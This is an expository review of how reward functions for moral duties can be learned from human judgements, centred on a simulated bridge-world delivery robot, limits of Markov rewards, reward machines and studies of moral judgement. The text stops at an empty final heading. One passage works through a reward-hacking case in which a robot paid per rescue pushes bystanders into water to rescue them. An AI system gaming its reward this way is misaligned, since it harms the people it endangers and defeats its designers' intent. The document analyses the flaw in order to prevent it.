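# Learning reward functions for moral duties from human judgements of what fulfils them

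## What it means to reward an agent for doing its duty

Machine ethics studies how autonomous systems, such as delivery robots and self-driving cars, can come to behave ethically. Much of its recent work relies on reinforcement learning, in which an agent (the program that chooses what the system does) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards and penalties. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed the papers that combine the two, up to the start of 2024, and sorted them by the part of the learning process that each team changed to get ethical behaviour. The most common change was to the reward, in twenty-two papers, followed by the agent's rule for choosing actions, in eight.

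The usual way to make a learning agent behave well is to reward it for good behaviour, which requires someone to decide what earns the reward. That decision is harder than it looks when the good behaviour is the performance of a duty. A duty, or moral obligation, is something the agent must do or refrain from doing whether or not that serves its task. Some duties are prohibitions, such as the duty not to push people into a river. Others are positive duties, which require the agent to bring something about, such as the rescue of a drowning person. Conduct fulfils a duty if a moral judge, the person or group whose verdicts set the standard for the agent, decides that it does. An engineer can guess those verdicts and write a reward to match, or collect them and derive the reward from them. The main reason to collect them is that an engineer can easily guess wrong.

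### How rewards shape conduct

Reinforcement learning divides the agent's world into situations, or states. In each state the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns a number to the step. In the usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, that number depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions over all or part of a run.

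Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with later rewards counted for less. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full if it arrives at the first step, as about 0.66 if it arrives at the fifth, and as about 0.39 at the tenth. Discounting lets a designer make an agent hurry without paying it for speed as such. The reward for a rescue can be the same whenever the rescue happens, but the return is higher if it happens soon. Where chance plays a part, the agent seeks the highest return on average.

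An untrained agent has no idea which actions lead to high returns. In Q-learning, one common method, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Over many runs, the estimates for earlier steps come to reflect the reward at the end of the path. Early in training the agent often acts at random to find out which actions lead to reward, and later it mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network computes the estimates, a method called deep Q-learning.

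Morality affects the agent's training only through the rewards. If two ways of crossing a bridge earn the same return, training doesn't teach the agent to prefer the one that people would approve of.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare examples of an agent's behaviour, and a program fits a reward model, a function that predicts their judgements. The agent then trains on the reward model's scores instead of a reward that an engineer wrote. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, place this method at the opposite end of a range from systems that follow hand-written rules, because in its pure form nobody states a moral principle and the agent has to learn its morality from the feedback. They argue for mixtures of the two. One such mixture is to state a duty in advance and learn from people what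 fulfils it.

### The bridge world

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes a small simulated world in which an agent has both a job and duties. A narrow bridge crosses the water between a northern and a southern shore. The agent starts in the north and has to deliver a package to a spot in the south as fast as it can. People wander about the map, and some fall into the water by accident. If the agent steps onto an occupied square of the bridge, it knocks the person there into the water. People in the water drown after a certain time unless the agent helps. The agent can move one square in any of four directions, stay where it is, or pull a person out of a neighbouring square of water.

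The agent should interrupt its delivery to rescue someone who is drowning, and it should not push anyone off the bridge to save time. These duties can conflict when one person is drowning and another is standing in the way on the bridge. Baum and colleagues ask only that the agent act on reasons that justify its choice, and they do not claim to know which choice is right.

Their paper contains no experiments. Dargasz (2025) ran the first ones in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis at Saarland University. Most of the maps were seven squares by seven, and people walked along fixed routes. In the basic version, a collision on the bridge always pushed the other person in, and anyone who reached one dangerous spot on the shore always fell. Each run, or episode, lasted at most 100 steps.

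The design separates what the agent ought to do from how to do it. The agent learned what it ought to do from a moral judge. When the agent breached a duty, the judge named the duty and the fact that gave rise to it (rescue, because there is a person in the water), and an algorithm turned these corrections into ranked rules. After 100 episodes of feedback, the agent had learned both duties and to put the rescue first when it could not meet both.

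The agent learned how to carry out its duties from rewards that Dargasz wrote by hand. One neural network learned to deliver the package from a task reward, a reward for the job itself, which was 1 for reaching the destination. Two other networks learned from duty rewards, which are meant to make the agent fulfil its duties. One learned to rescue people and received its reward when the last person left the water. The other learned to predict which action would knock somebody off the bridge. A shield, a filter that removes forbidden actions before the agent can take them, then blocked any action whose predicted risk exceeded 0.8. The rescue network took over when the agent's rules required a rescue. If the rules required only that it not push anyone, the agent continued its delivery using the actions the shield allowed.

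### Knowing the duty and knowing what fulfils it

The agent did well on these rewards. In 1,000 test episodes of a world that included the awkward case, it delivered the package every time and carried out a rescue in all 631 episodes in which somebody ended up in the water. It pushed someone off the bridge in 44 episodes, the same 44 in which its two duties conflicted and its ranking put the rescue first. The judge still kept issuing corrections, which Dargasz traced to two disagreements about conduct.

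The judge's rules for the bridge were stricter than the reward function. Under the rules, the agent broke its duty as soon as it stepped onto a bridge with a person on it, however far away that person was, and if it was already on the bridge it had to stop moving. The reward function penalised the agent only when someone went into the water, so the agent walked onto occupied bridges and only avoided collisions. It could hardly have learned to keep its distance, because the network for this duty trained on single-step episodes, which showed only whether the next move would push someone.

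The other disagreement was over whom to rescue first. With several people in the water, the judge's rules sent the agent by the shortest path to the person who had fallen in earliest, but the agent went to the nearest. It was rewarded only when the water was empty, and the amount did not depend on who had been waiting longest, so all that mattered was emptying the water quickly. If the agent knocked a person off the bridge on its way to a rescue, it would therefore pull that person out before continuing to the one it had set out to save. Dargasz finds this reasonable in the circumstances, though it looks strange. The agent probably could not have followed the judge's order of rescue even if the reward had depended on it, because the experiments hid the drowning timer from the agent, and people's positions at a given moment do not directly show who fell in first.

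The judge's corrections could not fix either problem. Each correction consisted of a duty and a reason, and the agent disregarded it because it already had both. Similarly, a human supervisor would be telling the robot that it must rescue drowning people while it was already rescuing the wrong person.

Baum and colleagues identify a duty with the set of trajectories that realise it, and the agent acts in line with the duty when its next action is the first step of some trajectory in that set. An agent can know the duty, in the sense of having the rule that leads from a fact (a person is in the water) to an obligation (rescue them), without knowing which trajectories fulfil it. They took the first steps as given for every state and left learning them for later. The wording of the duty also helped to hide the problem, because the agent's duty to a person on the bridge was to "wait", which more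 or less names the conduct. The later wording, not to push, names a result to avoid and leaves the conduct open.

In the agent that Dargasz built, training determines which action fulfils a positive duty such as rescue. The only acceptable next action is the one that the trained rescue network picks. By its own standard, the agent therefore can never carry out a rescue incorrectly, however badly the network has learned, and only an outside observer can identify its mistakes.

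The faults in the bridge world are mild, and a reader may well see no moral failure in following a pedestrian across a bridge at a few squares' distance. But the same gap can allow much worse conduct. Dargasz imagines a reward for each person rescued. The agent could then earn more by pushing people into the water and pulling them out again, even though its rules about rescue were correct. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through conduct that the reward's designers did not want. The example is a thought experiment, and the agent was rewarded for having no one in the water to prevent such conduct, but it shows why correct rules are not enough.

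### Taking the reward from the judge

As a remedy, Dargasz proposes learning the reward from the judge too, by RLHF. The judge would then teach the agent both which duties it has and what counts as fulfilling them. Dargasz leaves this to future work, so the experiments provide no evidence on whether a learned reward would have closed either gap.

The judge in these experiments was a program, not a person. It had a fixed set of ranked rules and a module that translated each duty into acceptable moves. Dargasz presents these translations as plausible versions of what a person would expect. They may be, but nobody checked with people. The experiments show that an agent can have the right duties, in the right order, and still act in ways that its judge rejects. How often people would reject what this agent did is still unknown.

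Because the judge was a program, an easy fix in principle was to copy its rules into the reward function. Dargasz sets this aside because the program only stands in for people, who have no rulebook that an engineer could copy. People can, however, look at what the robot did and say whether it was acceptable. The main attraction of learning the reward from such verdicts is that it needs no rulebook.

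It is less clear that the judge should win every disagreement. An engineer could instead state the duty in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time, and compute a reward from that statement. An agent trained on this reward might find a better way to rescue people than the judge had thought of, but the people affected might not accept it. Dargasz leaves the choice open and suggests combining the two approaches, so that a formal statement supplies the first reward and feedback then revises the statement. In the nearest-first rescues, if going to the nearest person gets everyone out sooner, a judge who insists on rescuing people in the order they fell in may be wrong, and a reward learned faithfully from that judge would reproduce the error.

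### Does a reward turn duty into a quantity?

Baum and colleagues, who built the bridge world, are among those who object to using moral rewards at all. They argue that such rewards presuppose that one can quantify the moral quality of an action, and that an agent which acts on estimates of reward has no real justification to offer for what it does. Dargasz connects this objection with consequentialism, the family of ethical theories on which the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. Deontological theories judge acts by their conformity to rules or duties, and philosophers dispute whether all such theories can be restated in terms of consequences. If some cannot, then on this view a reward cannot express them.

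A simple calculation shows the practical side of the objection. Suppose an agent loses 1 for each push and gains 1 for each rescue, with no discounting. If it pushes one person off the bridge to save two others, it gains 1 overall. If the penalty for a push is 3 instead, it loses 1 overall. The engineer's choice of penalty therefore settles a long-disputed moral question for the agent, though the engineer quite possibly chose the number for some other reason.

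The usual reply is that a reward can serve as a training signal without being a theory of what makes acts right. A driving examiner who takes off points for running a red light does not believe that losing points is what makes running it wrong. Vishwanath and colleagues apply this distinction in their review, classifying work as deontological if researchers wrote down norms and then had an agent optimise a numerical function built from them. By that criterion, deontological and consequentialist papers are about equally common. This is a convention for sorting papers, and a critic could reject it. Tennant and colleagues likewise hold that a designer can build rewards from a range of traditional moral frameworks, including deontology.

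The critics' own practice gives the reply better support. The agent in Dargasz's experiments was trained with a reward to rescue people. The reward did not have to reflect how much a rescue is worth compared with a push, because the ranked rules settled conflicts between duties before any network took control. A reward used this way is a means of producing the conduct that a duty requires, and people can use it without accepting that duties are amounts of something.

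The reply is much weaker when the agent chooses by a single total reward. A penalty for pushing somebody, however large, is finite, so enough reward from elsewhere can outweigh it, even if people regard the prohibition as absolute. And because the agent maximises average reward, a one-in-ten chance of pushing somebody lowers that average by only a tenth of the penalty. Learning the penalty from judges is an improvement, because it then reflects their verdicts instead of an engineer's guess, but other rewards can still outweigh it.

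Keeping quantities out of the decision also has drawbacks. In one set of 1,000 runs, Dargasz placed the agent in the awkward case every time and gave the person in the water a 30 per cent chance of drowning at each step. The agent followed its ranking and rushed to the rescue regardless of the odds. It pushed the person on the bridge into the water in 450 runs and completed the rescue in only 413.

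## Writing the duty down and choosing a form of reward that can express it

A reward learned from people's verdicts can capture a duty only if its form can express that duty. Otherwise more verdicts will not help, because the fitting procedure finds only the best reward of the wrong form. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that most reward-learning algorithms try to fit a single Markov reward, which depends only on the present situation and action, and that for many tasks no such reward is right. Before collecting judgements, it therefore makes sense to write the duty down in enough detail to see what form of reward it needs.

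### Stating the duty

The robot can usually obey a prohibition, such as the duty not to push, while continuing its delivery. To fulfil a positive duty, such as rescue, it has to suspend the delivery until the person is safe. Before any training, Dargasz classifies prohibitions as moral constraints and positive duties as moral goals. A constraint usually leaves several acceptable actions open, whereas a goal calls for the agent's best effort, on the ground that a rescue is better sooner than later.

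A duty may also have a deadline. In the bridge world, a rescue fails for good when the person drowns. Computer scientists call a requirement that can be broken beyond repair in this way a safety property. Dargasz also describes a version of the world in which people cannot climb out of the water but never drown. The duty to get them out eventually is a liveness property, because the robot could still comply later whatever has happened so far. A judge who watches a run of 100 steps can therefore never strictly find a breach. In practice, judges will lose patience at different points unless the designer writes a deadline into the duty.

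Leaving this unsettled affects what the robot does. On one of Dargasz's maps, the robot could make a small detour to deliver its package on the way to a person who is stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. Dargasz thinks this would probably be permissible. But the robot goes straight to the person, because its rescue network takes over whenever somebody is in the water, whether or not the rescue can wait.

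Some duties depend on the past. Suppose the robot promises a man on the northern shore that it will come back for his letter. An hour later, the map looks the same as if the robot had made no promise, but the robot still owes him a visit. The map also doesn't show the order in which people fell into the water, which mattered to the judge in the bridge world.

Finally, a duty may leave some choice about how to fulfil it. A robot that ought to help people with their shopping now and then can choose whom to help and when. Philosophers since Kant have called such duties imperfect. No single refusal breaches the duty, but refusing everybody does, so a judge who sees one refusal at a time will find no breach.

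### What a Markov reward cannot express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied which tasks a designer can convey to an agent through a Markov reward. They considered three ways of stating a task.

The designer can name a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the set if every acceptable policy earns the same return from the starting state and every other policy earns less. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may earn different returns as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one. The designer can instead rank policies, for instance by placing a robot that ignores drowning people below one that reaches them slowly, and can leave some pairs unranked. A third option is to rank trajectories, which lets the designer specify how a goal should be reached. For example, a delivery within thirty steps with nobody hurt could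 rank first, and a safe return to the depot within twenty steps could rank second.

Abel and colleagues prove that each of these three includes tasks that no Markov reward can express, and one small example shows this for all three. It has two situations with the same two actions in each, and a policy is acceptable if it takes each action in exactly one situation.

The example is easy to read as a duty with latitude. On its round, a robot passes first Ana and then Ben, who are both struggling with heavy bags. It has time to help one of them and ought to do so, but it may choose which. Let a be the reward for helping Ana and a₀ the reward for walking past her, and let b and b₀ be the same for Ben. The returns are:

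- help Ana only: a + γb₀
- help Ben only: a₀ + γb
- help both: a + γb
- help neither: a₀ + γb₀

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + a₀ + γ(b + b₀), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy had a higher return than each unacceptable one, the acceptable pair would have the larger sum. The two sums are equal whatever numbers we choose, so no choice can rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones.

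A few example rewards show the problem. If every act of help earns 1, the robot earns the most by helping both people. If it earns 1 for helping Ana and 1 for walking past Ben, then with γ at 0.9 it gets 1.9 for helping Ana alone and nothing for helping Ben alone, although the duty treats these as equally good. The reward for what the robot does when it reaches Ben would have to depend on whether it helped Ana, but a Markov reward cannot depend on past actions in this way. Changing the discount factor does not fix this. The same arithmetic shows that a Markov reward also cannot express a duty to treat the two people alike by helping both or neither.

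If the duty is instead to help at least one of them, a reward of 1 for each act of help puts all three acceptable policies above helping neither, which satisfies the looser criterion. But any reward that gives the three acceptable policies equal returns also gives helping neither the same return. The designer is left with a reward under which helping both is best, so a well-trained robot will help both every time, even though people would call that going beyond the call of duty.

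Abel and colleagues also estimated how often the problem arises. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward that expressed them, and this was more common when the policies in a set were less alike. Random sets of policies are not moral duties, and Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may not hold elsewhere, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real duty will have no reward that expresses it. It does suggest being most careful with duties that leave latitude, since they permit very different conduct.

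When a suitable reward exists, linear programming can find it efficiently. A policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights reflect how often and how early the policy takes each action in each state. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality in the rewards. Linear programming either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. Abel and colleagues tried this on a small grid with a goal, a fire and a slippery floor, where the acceptable policies stayed well away from the fire. With the constructed reward, Q-learning quickly found an acceptable policy. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it came close to an acceptable policy but did not reach one.

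### Duties about what remains possible

The method just described requires full knowledge of how the world responds to each action. Abel and colleagues prove that this knowledge can be essential, because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several worlds but no single reward that works in all of those worlds.

Skalse and Abate describe a family of tasks for which this is normal. They call them modal tasks because they concern what could happen as well as what does. Their example is an instruction to always remain able to return to the start, which an agent can obey without ever returning. A similar duty for the robot in the bridge world would be to never go anywhere that would leave it unable to get back to help someone.

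Suppose a ledge beside the river has a ramp leading off it, so the robot can use the ledge as a shortcut and do no harm. On another map the ramp has collapsed, and a robot that steps onto the ledge is stuck there. A designer with the second map can look for every such square and penalise it, and the result is an ordinary Markov reward. But that reward would penalise a harmless shortcut on the first map, and a reward written for the first map would let the robot walk into the trap on the second. A Markov reward is in effect a fixed table of numbers for states and actions, and the table doesn't include the condition of the ramp.

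Skalse and Abate prove the general version. For any modal task and any given environment, some ordinary reward ranks the policies the same way the task does. But no single reward does this in every environment, unless the task doesn't actually depend on the environment.

A designer could respond by penalising the ledge everywhere and accepting some detours. That may be good enough for a few known hazards, but it forbids conduct that the duty permits, and a new map may contain traps that nobody has listed. Skalse and Abate object that listing dangerous states by hand defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let an agent find its way in a world that nobody has described to it. They prefer to let the reward depend explicitly on how the environment works. They mention existing algorithms that do this for particular tasks, such as avoiding side effects, but only sketch a more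 general method.

This extra effort is worthwhile because the simulation in which the robot trains may make the river look safer than it is, so a robot that only avoids accidents in the simulation may still have one in the real world. Avoiding places where an accident could easily happen gives the robot some margin for this error.

### Adding memory

The problem with Ana and Ben goes away if the state also records whether the robot has already helped Ana on this round. The designer can then give no reward at Ana's side. At Ben's side, the robot gets a reward of 1 for walking past if it has helped Ana, or for helping Ben if it has not. With γ at 0.9, each of the two acceptable courses of action has a return of 0.9, and the other two have a return of 0. The robot also has to observe whether it has helped Ana, or it may be unable to act on that fact.

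A promise can be handled the same way, with a marker that the robot sets when it makes the promise and clears when it keeps it. A deadline requires a clock. This remedy suits duties that depend on a few facts the designer can name in advance. Each yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. A reward that depends on the entire history becomes harder to learn as the history gets longer, which is one reason Abel and colleagues considered only Markov rewards.

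Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed a tidier way to organise the memory, called a reward machine. It is a small diagram of modes in which events trigger moves between modes, and each move carries a reward. A machine for the promise could start in "nothing owed", move to "visit owed" when the robot promises to visit, then return to "nothing owed" and give a reward of 1 when the robot makes the visit. The reward then depends only on the current state, the action and the mode, so ordinary training methods work again. Reward machines suit promises, as well as duties whose steps have to come in a certain order.

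Drawing the diagram by hand is laborious for a complicated duty. The designer can instead write a formula in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and leave it to a program to build the machine. The duties above might read:

- always: the robot does not push anyone
- always: if someone is in the water, that person is out within 20 steps
- always: if the robot has promised a visit, it eventually makes the visit

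*LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) shows how to translate specifications in this logic and other formal languages into reward machines. The approach suits promises, and duties with deadlines or a fixed order of steps. If the formula contains "eventually" without a time limit, no finite run can violate it, so the designer has to reward the visit itself and rely on discounting to make the robot hurry.

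Formulas have two limits. Linear temporal logic describes only what actually happens, as Skalse and Abate note, so it cannot state the duty to remain able to return. Logics that describe branching futures can express many duties of that kind. The second limit is that, in any logic, somebody still has to decide what counts as pushing, for example whether it includes brushing against a person who then steps back and falls. The formula specifies when the duty applies and for how long, and the judges' verdicts can settle what its words cover.

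### Limits and strict priority

Memory cannot turn a finite penalty into an absolute prohibition. One way round this is to keep the duty out of the reward, measure breaches separately and set a limit on them. The agent then seeks the highest task reward among the policies that stay within the limit.

Dargasz sets up the bridge world in this way as a formal exercise, with separate costs of 1 for when the robot pushes somebody in and when somebody drowns. Limits of zero on both costs forbid both events, which may leave the robot with no permissible action when one person is drowning and another blocks the bridge. A limit of zero on pushes and one on drownings puts the prohibition on pushing first. Costs with limits suit prohibitions well and can also handle a rescue with a deadline, although Dargasz doubts that a duty to change tasks is a constraint. They cannot enforce a duty without a deadline,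 because there is never a step at which to apply the cost.

A limit can also set a minimum, which suits duties with latitude. The robot must give at least a certain amount of help over time, and beyond that it is free to deliver packages. The designer need not specify whom it should help or when, and the robot gains nothing by helping more than the duty requires.

Skalse and Abate show that, in general, a single Markov reward cannot express such a limit. If a single Markov reward reproduces some way of combining several rewards, it must be equivalent to a weighted sum of them. Under a weighted sum, one more act of help is always worth the same number of deliveries. Under a minimum, help takes precedence over any number of deliveries until the robot has given enough of it, and further help then counts for nothing.

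Under strict priority, the designer ranks the rewards and the agent compares policies on the first, using the second only to break ties. No gain on the second reward can make up for a loss on the first. This suits duties with a fixed order of importance, as in the bridge world, where the agent learned to rank rescue above not pushing. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward cannot reproduce this ordering either, apart from degenerate cases such as two rewards that rank all policies identically.

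Both results use a demanding standard, because a single reward must rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. Skalse and Abate argue that this standard is justified because training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others affects what the agent ends up doing. A weaker standard requires only that one chosen policy come out best. Some Markov reward can always meet it, as long as that policy is a fixed rule from states to actions. The weaker standard is enough for a designer who trusts training to find the optimum.

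Strict priority also has a practical weakness. When outcomes depend on chance, two policies seldom tie exactly on the first reward, so the second reward seldom affects the choice. A robot that puts "never push" strictly first would wait all day at the end of the bridge if that made a one-in-a-million risk of a push even slightly smaller.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keep the duty as a formula instead of converting it into numbers. They use deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to write what an agent ought to see to, with a probability attached. For example, the agent ought to see to it that, with probability at least 0.5, it reaches its goal and avoids a pit. They illustrate why this is needed with a home-care robot that is rewarded for quickly getting through a medication reminder, a shower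 and breakfast. The household expects breakfast to follow the shower on most days and medication to follow breakfast except on fasting days, and does not mind if the person lingers over coffee. A reward for speed is simple to write, but they consider a reward that balances all these expectations full of pitfalls.

Ordinary policy improvement starts with some policy and repeatedly changes its actions wherever that raises the return. Makarova and Abbas build the formula into every step. They prove that the procedure reaches a policy that satisfies the formula and is locally optimal among such policies, though a better one may exist elsewhere. They tested the method on sample decision processes, with formulas they wrote themselves and no human judges. The method looks most useful for prohibitions and deadlines in worlds where nobody can guarantee compliance. Makarova and Abbas concede that a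 threshold such as 0.5 can seem arbitrary, but reply that engineers often derive such numbers from the failure rates of components. For a moral duty there may be no failure rates, and the judges would have to say how much risk they accept.

### The rescue reward in numbers

The form of the reward can make a robot act wrongly even when the duty is as simple as rescue. In Dargasz's thought experiment, a robot rewarded for each rescue has an incentive to push people in so that it can rescue them. We can use invented numbers to illustrate how strong this incentive is and what it takes to remove it.

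Let each rescue earn 1, and let the discount factor be 0.9. The robot spends one step getting into position and then repeats a cycle of four steps, in which it pushes a bystander into the water on the second step and pulls him out on the fourth. The rewards arrive at steps 5, 9, 13 and so on, and the return is

0.9⁴ + 0.9⁸ + 0.9¹² + … = 0.6561 / (1 − 0.6561) ≈ 1.91

A robot that makes one genuine rescue at step 5 and then leaves people alone earns a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, while a robot that pushes people earns almost three times as much.

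If each push, at steps 3, 7, 11 and so on, carries a penalty p, the first cycle contributes 0.9⁴ − 0.9²p. Later cycles contribute the same amount, scaled down by discounting, so pushing lowers the robot's total reward if p is greater than 0.9², or 0.81. This threshold depends on how soon the rescue follows the push, and rises to 0.9 if the robot can pull the person out on the next step. A penalty of 1 is always enough, because the rescue comes after the push and discounting shrinks the later reward. But the penalty applies only to pushes. A robot that blocks the safe path, so that people walk along the dangerous part of the shore, incurs no penalty and is still rewarded for the rescues.

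Dargasz's own rescue reward contains no penalty for pushing. The thesis rewards the agent for a step that begins with at least one person in the water and ends with none. If someone is already in the water, pushing in a second person adds no reward and delays the reward for the rescue, so the definition discourages pushing in that case.

It does not protect a lone bystander. Suppose one person is standing on the bridge, the water is empty and nobody is going to fall in. The robot earns nothing by leaving the person alone, but if it pushes them in and completes the rescue at step 5, the water goes from occupied to empty and it earns 0.66. Dargasz ended each training episode of the rescue network once the water was empty, which stops the robot from doing this repeatedly but does not remove the reward for doing it once. Elsewhere in the thesis, Dargasz suggests a combined reward that also subtracts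 1 for each push. The robot would then end up with 0.66 − 0.81, or about −0.15, so it would have no incentive to push.

The finished agent closes this gap in the reward by dividing the work between networks. The rescue network gets control only when somebody is already in the water, and the shield guards the bridge at other times. An agent that learned everything from this one reward would lack this protection.

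Another flaw in the written definition is that it would give the agent its rescue reward when the last person in the water drowns, because people who drown leave the map and the water becomes empty. The program evidently worked differently, since in the runs with a 30 per cent risk of drowning at each step, the agent earned the reward only for its 413 completed rescues. The written rule would have given the reward in nearly all 1,000 runs.

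A reward machine could record how each person got into the water and reward only rescues that the robot did not make necessary. But a robot that knocked somebody in by accident would then have no incentive to pull that person out, though most people would think its duty to do so was even stronger. A small penalty for every time step that anyone spends in the water avoids this problem. The robot cannot gain by pushing people in, because a rescue only stops the penalty, and it does best to rescue people quickly, whoever caused them to fall in. However, the penalty also stops when a person drowns, so a rescue at the last moment would gain the robot almost nothing unless the designer added a separate, much larger penalty for a drowning.

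## Choosing the judges, the questions and the number of answers

After choosing a form for the reward, the designer still needs its numbers, such as the size of the penalty for a push and how late a rescue can come before it counts as a failure. If these numbers are based on people's judgements, they depend heavily on which people the designer asks, how the question is worded, what the judges know about the situation and how often they answer.

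### Who judges

The delivery robot's users know the job and are easy to reach, but as judges they are biased towards speed, because they benefit when the robot hurries and pedestrians on the bridge face the danger. Those pedestrians have the opposite bias, since a late parcel doesn't affect them. A representative sample of the town would include both groups, but perhaps only a handful of its members would ever have used the bridge. Ethicists have usually thought harder than the other groups about conflicts between duties, but they still disagree about them.

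Dargasz describes the moral judge as a designated authority, such as a group of stakeholders, and argues that not just anyone should have this power over the robot's conduct. Builders who justify the robot's rules only by popular approval may unknowingly commit themselves to ethical relativism, roughly the view that an act is right if the community accepts it. Dargasz suggests including ethicists among the judges. The designer could also give the agent a starting set of reasons that many ethical theories support, and let feedback refine it. This should work for the duty to rescue, which hardly any theory rejects. It would help less in deciding whether to knock one person into the river to reach another, because the theories disagree about that.

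Different people can judge different questions. People who use the bridge can judge well whether a robot two squares behind them is a threat or only a nuisance. But they have no special insight into whether a rescue justifies pushing someone, and the whole town, or its ethicists, may have a better claim to decide that. Much of the research on moral judgement uses online survey panels, which are convenient but do not clearly represent any of these groups.

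### What to ask them

A designer could ask whether the robot's action was bad, permissible or wrong, or whether the robot deserves blame. In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychology, Malle (2021) argues that people make a different kind of judgement when they answer each question. They can call almost anything bad, including an accident. When they decide what is permissible, required or forbidden, they are usually thinking of a deliberate future act. They call an act wrong after somebody has deliberately done it, and they consider that person's reasons. They consider the most information when they assign blame: the outcome, who caused it, whether that person meant to, whether that person had a good reason, and whether that person could and should have prevented it.

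The choice of question can change the result a good deal. In an experiment that Malle describes, people read about a runaway train and a switch that would divert it, saving several people but leaving one to die. When the researchers asked whether diverting the train was permissible, 65 per cent said yes. They told another group that somebody had diverted it, and asked whether that was morally wrong. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35 per cent should have said yes, but 49 per cent did. People mostly defended their answers about permissibility by pointing to consequences, and their answers about wrongness more by pointing to norms and to what the agent had in mind.

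Other studies found little or no difference between words such as "wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy". Malle suspects that these studies missed a difference because they asked about completed actions and used rating scales throughout, but admits that nobody has yet done a thorough comparison. It is therefore unclear how much the wording matters. A designer can easily test this for a particular duty by randomly splitting a pilot group in half and giving each half a different wording.

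For a duty, the natural question to ask judges is what the robot was required or forbidden to do. Asking how much they blame the robot is less suitable because blame depends more on the outcome. Suppose the robot steps onto an occupied bridge twice, and somebody falls in only the second time. Its choice was equally careless both times, but people will probably blame it more for the second. A reward learned from blame would then mostly penalise the falls, much like the hand-written reward that let Dargasz's agent walk onto occupied bridges. If judges are asked whether the robot was permitted to step onto the bridge, the learned reward penalises the step itself.

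"Permissible" and "required" also need separate questions if the duty leaves latitude. When Ana and Ben both have heavy bags, the robot is required to help one of them, but neither is entitled to be the one it helps. The designer should keep to one wording, because survey research has found that people do not treat "not forbidden" as equivalent to "permitted".

Judges can also say how strong a duty is. In four online studies, Malle, in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020), tested whether people agree on the relative strength of words such as "frowned upon" and "forbidden". They largely do. Average rankings of the words in one study and average ratings in another had a correlation of 0.98. In the last study, 190 people rated how strongly a community wants a behaviour, or wants to prevent it, if somebody there describes it with a given word. The final scale has five words on each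 side, with these average ratings out of 11:

| Doing this is… | Rating | Doing this is… | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| required | 10.30 | forbidden | 10.58 |
| expected | 8.87 | barred | 9.47 |
| called for | 7.31 | unacceptable | 7.31 |
| encouraged | 6.31 | objectionable | 5.89 |
| suggested | 5.36 | frowned upon | 4.25 |

With a scale like this, a judge could call following a pedestrian closely "frowned upon" and pushing one "forbidden" without having to invent numbers. But the designer should not use the ratings as penalties, because Malle does not know whether the steps between words are equal. Even if they were, a robot that added up the ratings would treat three frowned-upon acts (12.75) as worse than one forbidden act (10.58), a judgement nobody in these studies made.

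### Norms for robots and norms for people

The question also has to make clear that a robot is acting. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz used a dilemma in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save four. People blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for making the sacrifice, but blamed a human more for making the sacrifice. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes a project of over 80 randomised experiments, whose researchers concluded that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions.

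*Innocence over utilitarianism* (2023), a study of rescues from boating accidents, suggests that people do not always want a rescue robot to save as many people as it can. Eight experiments with 3,752 participants in total compared judgements of robots and human lifeguards. People thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent victim than of one that rescued two people who had caused the accident. A web survey of about 19,000 people found the same pattern. According to the University of Helsinki's *Robots as rescuers are not allowed to make mistakes*, an account of the same research, people wanted the rescuer to save the greater number only if everyone involved was equally to blame or equally blameless. They had this preference for human rescuers too, but condemned a robot more strongly for going against it. These results may look so different from those of the earlier dilemmas because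 the earlier dilemmas all offered the option of doing nothing and these rescues did not.

A reward for each person saved would therefore sometimes produce rescues that people condemn. A reward that matched people's verdicts would require the robot to work out, while the victims were still in the water, who had caused the accident. A designer could reasonably decline to build such a robot, even if most people would want it.

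The evidence on whether people assign different duties to humans and robots is mixed. In some later studies that Malle reviews, people blamed humans and machines differently but gave similar answers about what each should do. If that were true in general, a designer could avoid most of the problem by asking only what the robot should do. But in the trolley experiments, people also expected robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person to save four, so it is safer to describe the robot and, if possible, show it. The drawback of showing it is that its appearance may affect people's judgements. Malle and Scheutz found their difference in blame only for a mechanical-looking robot and not for a humanoid one. There seems to be no good reason why a robot's appearance should change what it owes to a drowning person, so a designer would probably want to remove that difference from the reward.

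### The form of the answer

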